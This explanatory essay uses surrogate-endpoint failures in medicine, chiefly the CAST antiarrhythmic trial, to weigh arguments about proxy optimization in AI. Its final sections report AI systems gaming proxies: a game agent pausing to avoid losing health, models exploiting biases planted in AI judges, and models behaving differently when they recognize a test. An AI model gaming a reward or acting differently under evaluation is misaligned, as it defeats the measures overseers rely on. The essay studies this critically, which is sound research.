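# Surrogate endpoints in medicine as evidence about proxy optimization in AI

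## Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, is a measurement or sign that a medical trial uses in place of a clinical outcome. The clinical outcome is how a patient feels, functions or survives, which is what matters to them directly. Blood pressure can serve as a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks, and the size of a tumour on a scan as a surrogate for how long a cancer patient lives. Researchers usually measure both in randomized trials, which assign patients at random to the treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, an inert copy of the drug. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the outset, apart from chance differences, so a large difference between them at the end is probably due to the treatment.

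Mike Lauer, a deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health, gives the usual reasons for relying on surrogates in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018): such trials are easier, faster and cheaper, because they typically need fewer patients. The saving can be enormous. For a yes-or-no result, a standard approximation for the number of patients in each group is

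n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of patients who have the result in each group, and the two z values reflect how much risk of error the designers accept. For example, the designers of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a heart trial of the late 1980s, assumed that 11% of patients would die suddenly over three years, according to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The formula then gives about 1,330 patients per group. The designers planned for 4,400 in all, because real trials have to allow for dropouts and slow recruitment. Suppose instead that the trial had only tested whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and that this happened in 75% of patients on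 a drug and 25% on placebo (made-up figures). The same formula gives 13 per group, and the result would be known within weeks.

A proxy is a measure that someone uses in place of their real goal, and a surrogate is a proxy used in medicine. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law is now the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people make the measure a target. The proxy may then improve while the real outcome either does not change, which is a null failure, or gets worse, which is a reversal.

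AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Training requires a score that a computer can produce repeatedly, and an intention can't be used directly as that score, so developers train and test on proxies, such as the score from a reward model (a model trained to imitate human judgments of quality). Writers on AI point to medical reversals as evidence of what optimizing hard for a proxy can do, and CAST is the case they have most reason to cite.

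### The case for suppressing extra heartbeats

Many heart attack survivors have ventricular premature beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers ahead of the regular rhythm. Patients often do not notice them, but DeMets and Friedman associate them with a fourfold increase in mortality. The background risk was already high. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15 percent of patients die in the year after recovering from a heart attack, about half of them suddenly and presumably from a disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

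Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. Flecainide reached the US market in 1986 and encainide in 1987, while moricizine was still investigational there when CAST began. Maloney (1989) explains in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the US Food and Drug Administration had labelled encainide and flecainide for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, and for less severe ones that caused symptoms, if the physician judged the benefit worth the risk. Doctors prescribed them well beyond these uses, often to suppress benign extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989.

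Doctors reasoned that because extra heartbeats predict sudden death and the drugs remove them, the drugs should prevent sudden death. Lauer recalls that many doctors found this so obvious that they thought a placebo-controlled trial would be unethical.

The direct evidence was much weaker than this confidence suggested. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a 1983 systematic review found no sign that such drugs reduced deaths, and that some trials with unfavourable results went unreported for commercial reasons. Beta blockers did reduce deaths, but they act on the heart in several ways, so their success did not show that the benefit came from suppressing extra beats. Defenders of the other drugs could fairly reply that the earlier trials were small, often did not select patients with frequent extra beats, and may have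 used the wrong drugs or doses. A pilot study for CAST, with 500 patients, was large enough to show that the drugs suppressed extra beats but too small to show how they affected deaths.

Cardiologists also drew confidence from a more misleading source, their experience with patients. David Rind, who was a hospital resident in 1988, describes this in Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*. Cardiologists tried one drug after another on patients with dangerous arrhythmias until one suppressed the arrhythmia. Patients for whom they found such a drug lived much longer than those for whom they found none, which looked like proof that suppression saves lives. Rind asked the specialists how they knew they weren't just identifying people who would have done better anyway.

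### How CAST tested it

CAST could answer Rind's question because of the order of its steps. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which funded the trial, describes them in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients wore a portable heart monitor for at least 18 hours and qualified if they had six or more ventricular premature beats an hour. They also had to have a weakened heart, which the investigators judged by the ejection fraction. This is the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. The upper limit was 0.55 for patients within 90 days of their heart attack and 0.40 for the rest.

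Then came a run-in phase in which all patients knew they were taking active drug. Doctors tried one or more of the three drugs on each patient, looking for one that cut the extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Only patients who reached both thresholds and tolerated the drug were then randomly assigned to either that drug or a matching placebo. In the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered the run-in, and 1,727 (75%) of them responded and were randomized.

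So the surrogate had already improved in every patient before the comparison started. If the drug group did badly, a failure to suppress the beats could not be the reason. Because the placebo group also consisted of responders, the trial avoided the flaw that Rind had spotted. If anything, the design favored the drugs, because it excluded patients whose arrhythmia got worse on them.

The same optimism shaped the trial's statistical design. The investigators planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, because they did not intend the trial to demonstrate harm. An independent board that reviewed the data during the trial demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman note that the board did not expect to need the harm boundary.

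### What happened to the patients

The board first saw results in September 1988, with the two groups labeled Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y, the active treatment. Because there had been so few events, the members chose not to learn which group was which and to meet again in six months. By April 1989, when about 15% of the expected events had been recorded, the results had crossed the boundary for harm, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

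The table gives the counts from the 1989 report and from the final data, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| Count | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989: deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| 1989: deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| Final: deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests, any cause | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 2.4 |
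| Final: deaths only | 56 of 755 (7.4%) | 25 of 743 (3.4%) | 2.2 |

Two of these rows are often misreported as counting only deaths. The 33 and 9 include people whose hearts stopped but who survived. So do the final 63 and 26, which Journal Watch (1991) reported as patients who "had died". DeMets and Friedman's breakdown shows that 7 of the 63 and 1 of the 26 were resuscitated. Excluding these survivors, the death rate was still more than twice as high on the drugs, or roughly one extra death for every 25 patients over ten months.

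The estimate shrank as more data came in. For deaths and arrests from arrhythmia, the ratio fell from 3.6 in the 1989 report to about 2.6 in the final data (43 against 16). The September 1988 count of 19 to 3 would have been 22 to 10 if every clinic had reported its events by then. Early counts in a trial that stops early deserve some suspicion, but in CAST the direction of the effect never changed, and the 1989 confidence interval for the ratio of total deaths (1.6 to 4.5) was well above 1.

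In the final data, cardiac deaths and arrests not caused by arrhythmia were also more common on the drugs than on placebo (17 versus 5), so the drugs' effects went beyond heart rhythm.

### Moricizine and CAST-II

Few patients had received moricizine, because it suppressed the beats less well, and its early results slightly favoured it. The trial therefore continued as CAST-II, comparing moricizine alone with placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) lists the protocol changes, which aimed to enrol sicker patients who had had a heart attack 4 to 90 days earlier, an ejection fraction of 0.40 or less, and more serious arrhythmias than those in the original trial.

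The most useful change in CAST-II was to randomize patients from the first dose of the run-in. In the first trial everyone had taken active drug at that stage, so when deaths in the run-in looked higher than expected, there was no control group to compare them with. During the two-week run-in of CAST-II, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine (2.6%) died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 (0.5%) on placebo or no treatment. The board stopped the trial in the summer of 1991, partly because of this result and partly because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely. Among the patients who went on to long-term treatment, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40).

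Encainide and flecainide are a clear reversal. Moricizine is a mixed case, harmful in the first two weeks and closer to a null failure afterwards, though the long-term numbers are too small to exclude moderate harm. Given the early deaths on moricizine, the first trial's published death rates may understate the risk of starting treatment, because they begin after the run-in and leave out anyone killed by the first doses.

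### The toll outside the trial

CAST changed practice quickly. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) report in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* that sales of the class of drugs that includes encainide and flecainide fell by 75%. Flecainide remains available, but its US label, which DrugCentral reproduces, carries a boxed warning with its own CAST figures of 16 deaths or nonfatal cardiac arrests among 315 patients on flecainide, against 7 among 309 on placebo.

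It is much less certain how many people the drugs killed in ordinary use. The commonly cited figure comes from Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, which, as Anderson and colleagues quote it, claimed more than 50,000 deaths from antiarrhythmic drugs in two years. Anderson's group tested the claim by fitting a straight line to the age-adjusted US death rate from coronary disease for 1982 to 1991, and found no bump as sales rose and fell. The rate fell from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 110 in 1988, near the peak of sales, and 103 in 1990. They calculated that an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have shown up easily.

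That is decent evidence against the largest estimates of the death toll. It is weaker evidence that the toll was small, since a national trend has many causes and a few thousand deaths could be too few to notice in it. We also can't simply apply the CAST death rates to all 200,000 users, because many took the drugs for other rhythm problems and had never had a heart attack.

### Why suppression had looked like a cure

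The investigators later examined a question close to Rind's by comparing 1,778 patients from the two trials whose extra beats had been easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats had been hard to suppress. The first group had about a 40% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest (relative risk 0.59). These patients were also less likely to have had heart failure or an earlier heart attack, and their hearts pumped better on average. Adjusting for such differences raised the relative risk only to 0.66, so ease of suppression provided some information about a patient's prospects that the other measurements did not.

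*Relations between heart failure, ejection fraction, arrhythmia suppression and mortality* (Hallstrom, Pratt and colleagues, 1995) found that heart failure and a low ejection fraction in CAST patients predicted both that the drugs would fail to suppress the abnormal beats and that the patient would die. The run-in had therefore selected patients with healthier hearts, which probably helps to explain why the placebo group's one-year mortality was only 3.9%. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) describes that rate as low compared with earlier studies. Some patients had also joined the trial long after their heart attack, when the most dangerous months had passed.

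A cardiologist who compared responders with non-responders would therefore have seen better survival among the responders even if the drugs did nothing, or even if they killed some responders, as they in fact did.

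## How a treatment can improve the marker and harm the patient

The cardiologists who trusted suppression had found a correlate of survival, a marker that predicts which patients will do well. The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets warned in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". For a marker to be a surrogate, a treatment's effect on it has to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome.

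*Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) summarizes a talk in which Fleming gave an example of the difference. A 1998 trial in patients with end-stage kidney disease compared two doses of Epogen, a drug that makes the body produce more red blood cells. The marker was hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. Within the groups, each 10 extra points of hematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so the expected result was at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, deaths rose by about 30%, which Fleming attributes partly to blood clots. The harm is less certain than in CAST, because the confidence interval for the ratio of deaths and heart attacks ran from 0.9 to 1.9. But even the lower end of that interval is only a 10% reduction, well short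 of the 25% expected from the correlation.

### Four causal diagrams

Fleming and DeMets first describe the case in which a surrogate is most likely to work. The disease affects the surrogate, the surrogate affects the clinical outcome, and the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate. They then diagram four cases that depart from this one.

**The surrogate is off the disease's causal path.** The disease causes both the marker and the bad outcome, but the marker does not cause the outcome. A treatment can then correct the marker and leave the patient as ill as before. Fleming gives the example of HIV in pregnancy. Mothers with low counts of CD4 immune cells are more likely to infect their babies, but raising the count with the drug interleukin-2 does not reduce transmission. Such a marker can still be good for diagnosis or for predicting how a disease will progress, because a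 correlation is enough for those uses.

**The treatment affects only the harm that the marker tracks.** Many diseases harm patients in several ways, and a marker may track only one of them. Fleming discusses gut bacteria that resist the antibiotic vancomycin and can cause bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted to measure whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut instead. But the bacteria also live on the skin, so a drug that cleared only the gut would leave that source of infection in place, and the marker would exaggerate the drug's benefit.

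**The treatment works by a path that the surrogate misses.** In this case, the surrogate hides a benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers planned to test interferon-gamma by measuring bacterial killing in the laboratory, partly because they did not want to give half the children three placebo injections a week. But they worried that the marker might mislead them, so they ran a placebo-controlled trial that measured infections. Serious infections fell by 70%, with no detectable change in the surrogates. Under the original plan, the researchers would probably have abandoned a drug that worked. Fleming speculated that the drug may have increased killing by too little for the test to detect, or may have helped antibiotics get into cells.

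Measuring a surrogate too early can hide a benefit too. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a trial of tight blood sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes. Early on, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, a surrogate for loss of sight, were trending the wrong way under tight control. Over longer follow-up, averaging six years, tight control clearly reduced visual impairment.

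**The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease.** Fleming puts encainide and flecainide in this category, along with milrinone, a drug that makes a failing heart contract more strongly. Milrinone improved the heart's output, exercise tolerance and symptoms. In *Effect of Oral Milrinone on Mortality in Severe Chronic Heart Failure* (1991), Packer and colleagues randomized 1,088 patients with severe heart failure to milrinone or placebo on top of standard treatment. On milrinone, 168 of 561 patients (30%) died, compared with 127 of 527 (24%) on placebo, or about one extra death for every 17 patients treated with the drug. Milrinone is a less clear-cut example than CAST because exercise tolerance and symptoms come close to how a patient functions and feels, which are clinical outcomes in themselves. It still counts as a case of better markers and worse outcomes if the outcome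 is survival.

Vesnarinone, another heart failure drug in DeMets's account, improved exercise tolerance and symptoms at 120 mg a day, but the investigators stopped that part of the trial early because 16 patients had died, compared with 6 on placebo. At 60 mg it improved neither, but only 13 of 239 patients died, compared with 33 of 238 on placebo. Anyone choosing a dose by exercise tolerance would have chosen 120 mg, the dose with more deaths than placebo. A later trial with 3,833 patients found that 60 mg also raised mortality, so the clinical outcome can mislead too if a trial records few deaths.

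Fleming and DeMets think the most plausible explanation for a surrogate's failure is usually that the treatment has effects independent of the disease process, though they call their diagnoses of individual cases speculation. When a treatment improves the marker but harms the patient, this explanation is almost unavoidable, because of their four diagrams, only the one showing such effects includes a way for the treatment to make patients worse. A treatment that only corrects an irrelevant marker doesn't help patients, and one that acts on only one of several disease pathways helps less than expected.

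Sodium fluoride shows why it is risky to assume that improving a marker will help the patient. Fluoride stimulates bone formation, and low bone density predicts fractures. In one trial, 202 women with postmenopausal osteoporosis took calcium and were randomly assigned to take either fluoride or a placebo with it. Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, but the women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 on placebo. Fluoride did not reduce spinal fractures either (163 against 136), although the spinal figures count fractures rather than women, and a few women with many fractures could account for much of the difference.

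A likely explanation is that fluoride produced more bone of poorer quality. This could count as an effect of the treatment itself, because fluoride changed the bone in a way that ordinary bone loss does not. It could equally count as a limitation of the marker, because density is only one of the things that make bone strong. The fracture counts are consistent with both descriptions.

### The Prentice criteria

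In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need for a trial to rely on it. His aim was that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true clinical outcome, the two central conditions are:

1. P(T | S) ≠ P(T)
2. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The first condition means that knowing a patient's surrogate value changes the probabilities of the different outcomes. The second means that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect, so once we know the surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better.

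The reason these conditions help is visible in one line of probability. The chance of an outcome under a given treatment is an average over the possible surrogate values s:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

The second condition lets us drop Z from the first factor. The treatment can then change the outcome only by changing how common each surrogate value is, so a treatment that doesn't affect the surrogate doesn't affect the outcome. For a yes-or-no surrogate, the first condition also guarantees that any effect on the surrogate produces some effect on the outcome.

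A correlate satisfies the first condition, and the doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide had good evidence of a correlation. The second condition is much harder to meet. To check it, researchers need a trial that records both the surrogate and the outcome under the treatment, and the surrogate was supposed to make such a trial unnecessary.

### Adding up the routes

In the simplest case, where effects add up and are the same for everyone, the diagrams reduce to a sum:

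total effect on outcome = (effect on marker × marker's effect on outcome) + effect by other routes

A hypothetical drug removes a dangerous sign in 50 of every 100 patients, and removing the sign lowers a patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points. By removing this marker, the drug prevents 1 death per 100 patients treated (0.50 × 2). If it also causes 6 deaths per 100 in another way, it adds 5 deaths per 100 overall.

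The doctors' theory is correct in this example, since removing the sign does save lives. A trial of the marker would find a large, real improvement, and so would a bigger or more precise one, but neither would include information about the 6 deaths. A better drug of the same kind would not help much either, because removing the sign in all 100 patients would prevent only 2 deaths.

A treatment's effects through other routes can include both benefits and harms. Fleming imagines a diabetes drug that reduces heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%, exactly as its effect on blood sugar would predict. The drug might work only through blood sugar, or it might also have a separate benefit and a separate harm that cancel out. A trial can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only the net effect. If the drug did have cancelling effects, blood sugar would still seem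 to account for its whole effect, but could fail as a surrogate for a second drug that shared the harm and lacked the benefit.

The second Prentice condition has a related weakness when the marker and the outcome share causes. As *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, comparing patients who have the same marker value is not the same as fixing the marker by experiment. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct a case where this difference matters. The treatment raises the marker by 1, and each unit of the marker improves health by 1, but the treatment also lowers health by 2 through a route that bypasses the marker, so its net effect on health is −1. A hidden factor in the example also raises the marker and damages health.

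When a treated and an untreated patient have the same marker value, the treatment accounts for part of the treated patient's value, so that patient probably has less of the hidden factor. With the numbers that Ma and colleagues chose, this difference adds exactly 2 units of health, which cancels the side harm. Treatment then appears irrelevant once the marker is known, and the second condition holds despite the side route. The cancellation requires finely tuned numbers, and a researcher who looked at the data would still notice that patients with higher markers are less healthy on average in this example. But a researcher who relied on the correct biological knowledge that the marker improves health would expect the treatment to help.

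### The surrogate paradox without a side route

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment worsens the outcome. The obvious cause is that the treatment also harms the patient in some way that bypasses the surrogate. But they showed that the paradox can arise even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

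An illustrative population of two equally large groups shows how. Higher numbers are better for both the marker and health.

| | Treatment's effect on marker | Effect of one unit of marker on health | Treatment's effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Group 2 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | −3 |

The treatment raises the marker by 1 on average, and each unit of the marker improves health by 1 on average. Every patient's health falls by 3, although multiplying the two averages predicts a gain of 1.

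The error is in multiplying averages. For two quantities a and b that vary between people,

average of (a × b) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance measures whether people with a high a also tend to have a high b. Here, people with a high a tend to have a low b, and the covariance is −4, so the total is 1 − 4 = −3. This is why Chen and colleagues conclude that one cannot predict the sign of the treatment's effect on the outcome from the signs of the two separate effects.

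The paradox can occur even when a higher marker is good for everyone. Suppose each unit of the marker instead improves health by 0.1 in group 1. The treatment still raises the marker by 1 on average, but group 1 gains only 0.3 in health while group 2 still loses 3, so the average patient loses 1.35. This happens because the treatment raises the marker in group 1, where it has little effect on health, and lowers it in group 2, where it has a large effect.

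The statistician Tyler VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, treats this mismatch as one of three sources of the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reproduces the questions he suggests asking about a proposed surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome without going through the surrogate? Might the association between surrogate and outcome come from confounding (a common cause of both)? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome the surrogate affects? Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox in general to unobserved confounders. In the example, group membership is the unobserved factor, and a researcher who could see it would find the harm by analysing each group separately.

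This explanation isn't necessary for any of the drug trials above. Clots, disturbed heart rhythms and brittle bone are simpler possible explanations, and there is direct evidence for some of them. But the two-group example shows that a thorough search for side effects cannot by itself make a surrogate safe.

### Assumptions that exclude the paradox

VanderWeele also gave conditions that together rule the paradox out, assuming that the trial assigns treatment at random. They have to hold within every type of patient, where a type includes all the common causes of the surrogate and the outcome:

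- A better surrogate value never worsens the expected outcome, with or without the treatment.
- At any given surrogate value, the treatment does not worsen the expected outcome.
- The treatment makes it at least as likely that the surrogate will exceed any given level.

The last condition requires more than a rise in the average marker. Group 2 violates it because treatment lowers the marker in that group, even though it raises the overall average.

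Nobody can check these conditions directly if some of the common causes are unknown. Wu, He and Geng (2011) found a version, which Ma and colleagues restate, that uses only what a trial can record. It requires that patients with higher surrogate values do at least as well on average in one of the trial's two groups, and that treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones at each surrogate value. Suppose also that the treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward. The argument then takes two steps. Start from the untreated group's average outcome and raise its surrogate values to match the treated group's. The expected outcome can't fall, if higher values go with better outcomes in the untreated group. Then replace the untreated outcome at each surrogate value with the treated one. Again it can't fall, and the result is the treated group's average outcome. (If higher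 values go with better outcomes only in the treated group, the same steps work in the opposite order.)

All this protects only the average patient. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with a common heart rhythm disorder, which prolongs life, but it also causes bleeding that kills some of the people who take it. Ma and colleagues give a numerical example in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody. The treatment improves the chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points overall, and the second Prentice condition holds. But the treatment also turns a good outcome into a bad one for 23.5% of patients, which the overall figure doesn't show because slightly more patients benefit.

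Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out two practical problems with such conditions. They are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that violates them may still lead to the right conclusion, which makes violations hard to interpret. The more serious problem is that researchers can check the conditions only in an earlier study that recorded the outcome. In a new trial that measures only the surrogate, they have to assume that the relationship between surrogate and outcome has not changed, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely to be exactly true. They propose simulating many ways the relationship might have changed, to see how large a change would make the treatment harmful. If a slight change is enough, a good result on the surrogate is not reassuring.

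## How far the medical cases support the argument about AI

CAST and the other medical reversals are instances of a general argument that people also apply to AI:

1. A proxy correlates with a goal, and someone optimizes the proxy.
2. The optimization also changes things that the proxy does not record, and some of these affect the goal.
3. So the goal can get worse while the proxy improves.

The conclusion is only that a reversal is possible, and one well-run trial can prove that. Many people who worry about AI hold the stronger view that optimizing hard for an imperfect proxy will probably end badly. For that to be true, the unrecorded changes have to harm the goal more than improving the proxy helps it, and the harm has to grow as optimization continues. It is much less clear that medicine supports either of these claims.

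Several works from 2026 compare AI evaluation with medicine and mostly borrow its standards of evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule from surrogate-endpoint theory that a proxy supports claims about a real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) draws on clinical trials, including their use of surrogates, to suggest how to test large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) for healthcare. Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) adapts a statistical test of surrogates to changes in AI products.

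Dan Luu's software essay *Goodhearting IQ, cholesterol, and tail latency* comes closer to the argument above. Luu discusses torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that improved cholesterol levels but substantially raised the risk of a heart attack. Luu later describes a game-playing AI that paused the game just before its character would have been killed, because a paused character loses no health.

### Where CAST fits among Goodhart effects

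Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, never mention medicine, but their taxonomy helps to say what kind of failure CAST was. They distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: choosing by a noisy proxy also selects for noise. The student with the top exam mark was probably a bit lucky, and knows slightly less than the mark suggests.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
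- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy or on its causes, and the intervention breaks the relationship.
- Adversarial: other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story that may not be true, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

CAST fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, where someone sets the metric directly and changes nothing else. Their example is a teacher who alters grades without affecting what the students have learned. If extra heartbeats are mainly a sign of a damaged heart, removing them is like altering the grade, and the patient's risk should stay the same.

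Metric manipulation alone would lead us to expect the drugs to have no effect on survival, so it explains why suppressing the surrogate did not save lives, but not why the drugs killed people. To cause deaths, the drugs must also have harmed patients through some route other than the surrogate, and the taxonomy gives no reason to expect such harm in any particular case.

### Famous failures are not a failure rate

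CAST is famous because it went so badly, while surrogates that worked get less attention. To judge how often surrogates mislead, we need records that include the successes.

Fleming and DeMets report how well the CD4 count tracked clinical benefit in HIV trials. The count improved in 7 of 8 trials that found a clinical benefit, and in 6 of 8 that did not. So 7 of the 13 trials with a favorable CD4 result (54%) found a benefit, compared with 8 of all 16 trials (50%), which makes CD4 a nearly useless surrogate in these trials. But a lack of benefit is not the same as harm, so the six misleading trials can't be assumed to be cases where the marker improved while patients got worse.

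Cholesterol was a much better surrogate in the large trial of simvastatin, a statin, where it fell by 25% and deaths fell by 30%. Regulators now approve some heart drugs for lowering LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, and HIV drugs for lowering the amount of virus in the blood. But even a good surrogate can fail. Torcetrapib was a reversal, and Luu also mentions a null failure, a Hoffmann-La Roche drug that improved cholesterol but had no effect on heart attacks.

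*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs given accelerated US approval based on surrogates never receive full approval after trials with clinical outcomes. This doesn't show how often drugs improve a surrogate but harm patients, because a drug can miss full approval without harming anyone. AI research has a similar gap. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a proxy damaged the true objective in 5 of 9 settings. But Pan's group built those proxies by hand to study the problem, so the result is weak evidence about proxies that developers choose in good faith.

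The weak form of the argument holds despite this objection, because one example is enough to show that a reversal is possible. Even a rare reversal may matter a great deal if the stakes are high enough. But CAST is not a sound basis for estimating how likely a given AI proxy is to fail.

### How hard anyone was optimizing

Nobody gamed the marker in CAST, and doctors were choosing among only three drugs. AI training searches far more widely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested best-of-n sampling with n as high as 60,000. In this method, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. They also used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

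A wider search isn't always more dangerous. Suppose a drug's effect on survival is the sum of a side effect and a benefit proportional to how well the drug suppresses extra heartbeats. If side effects are unrelated to suppression, choosing a stronger suppressor brings more benefit and, on average, no more harm. A wider search becomes dangerous when strong suppressors also tend to have worse side effects.

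Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats better than moricizine and did more harm over the long term, which is some evidence that stronger suppression went with greater danger. A common mechanism is plausible. All three drugs block sodium channels in heart cells, which slows the electrical signal that triggers each beat. That can stop extra beats, but in a scarred heart it can also let the signal circle back and start a lethal rhythm. If the same effect caused both the suppression and the harm, then selecting drugs for strong suppression also selected, to some extent, for dangerous ones. Three drugs are very weak evidence for a trend, although the two doses of vesnarinone showed a similar pattern in its first trial.

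The Alignment Forum discussion *when is goodhart catastrophic* models the same question mathematically, treating the proxy as the goal plus an independent error. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge successes, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from error, and selecting for them achieves nothing. If huge errors are rare enough, harder selection keeps helping. Even the bad case in this model is therefore no benefit rather than harm. One reviewer objects that independence is implausible, since the usual worry is that a proxy behaves differently in unfamiliar situations.

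Experiments can partly answer how thoroughly models learn to exploit a proxy's flaws during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges and trained models on the judges' scores. The models learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

CAST is in one respect a conservative example for AI, because the surrogate improved while the outcome worsened even with only three candidate drugs and nobody gaming the surrogate. It doesn't show how the harm would have grown if doctors had been choosing among 60,000 drugs.

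### Whether anyone can count the deaths

The CAST investigators found the harm because they could randomize patients and count who died, whereas years of ordinary use had not revealed it.

For many purposes, AI developers have better feedback than medical researchers. They can run the old and new versions of a model on the same thousand questions, check the answers against a key, and go back to the old version if the new one is worse. A cardiologist can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo for the same heart attack and compare the results.

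Some of the AI harms that people worry about most, such as a model causing a catastrophe when it has the chance, can't be tested in a randomized trial, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Even in milder cases, Schultzberg points out, a company that releases changes based on test scores alone no longer measures their real effect. The relationship between score and outcome can then drift without anyone noticing. The remedy is to run full experiments on a random share of the changes anyway.

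The medical cases are still relevant to the argument about AI, but the difference in feedback between medicine and AI makes them less reassuring. The known reversals in medicine are only those that someone could detect and tested for.

### When maximizing a proxy has to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) took a different approach, modeling the conditions that would guarantee a reversal. Their model describes the world as a list of valuable features, with limited resources that make it impossible to have as much as one likes of every feature. The proxy counts only some of these features. Maximizing it drives all the others down to their lowest possible level, because any resources used on them could go to a feature the proxy counts.

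Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that, under a further mathematical condition, true value must eventually fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth replies that their theorem guarantees this only if the uncounted features can fall far enough. Neth's example has two features, x and y (say, happiness and beauty), which cannot go below zero. True value is x + y, the cost limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Maximizing x pushes y to 0, so 2^x can be at most 19 and x ends at about 4.25.

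Whether that is harmful depends on the starting point. The third column of the table assumes that the optimizer leaves y unchanged until the limit forces it to cut y.

| Start (x, y) | Value at start | Highest value along the way | Value with x at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
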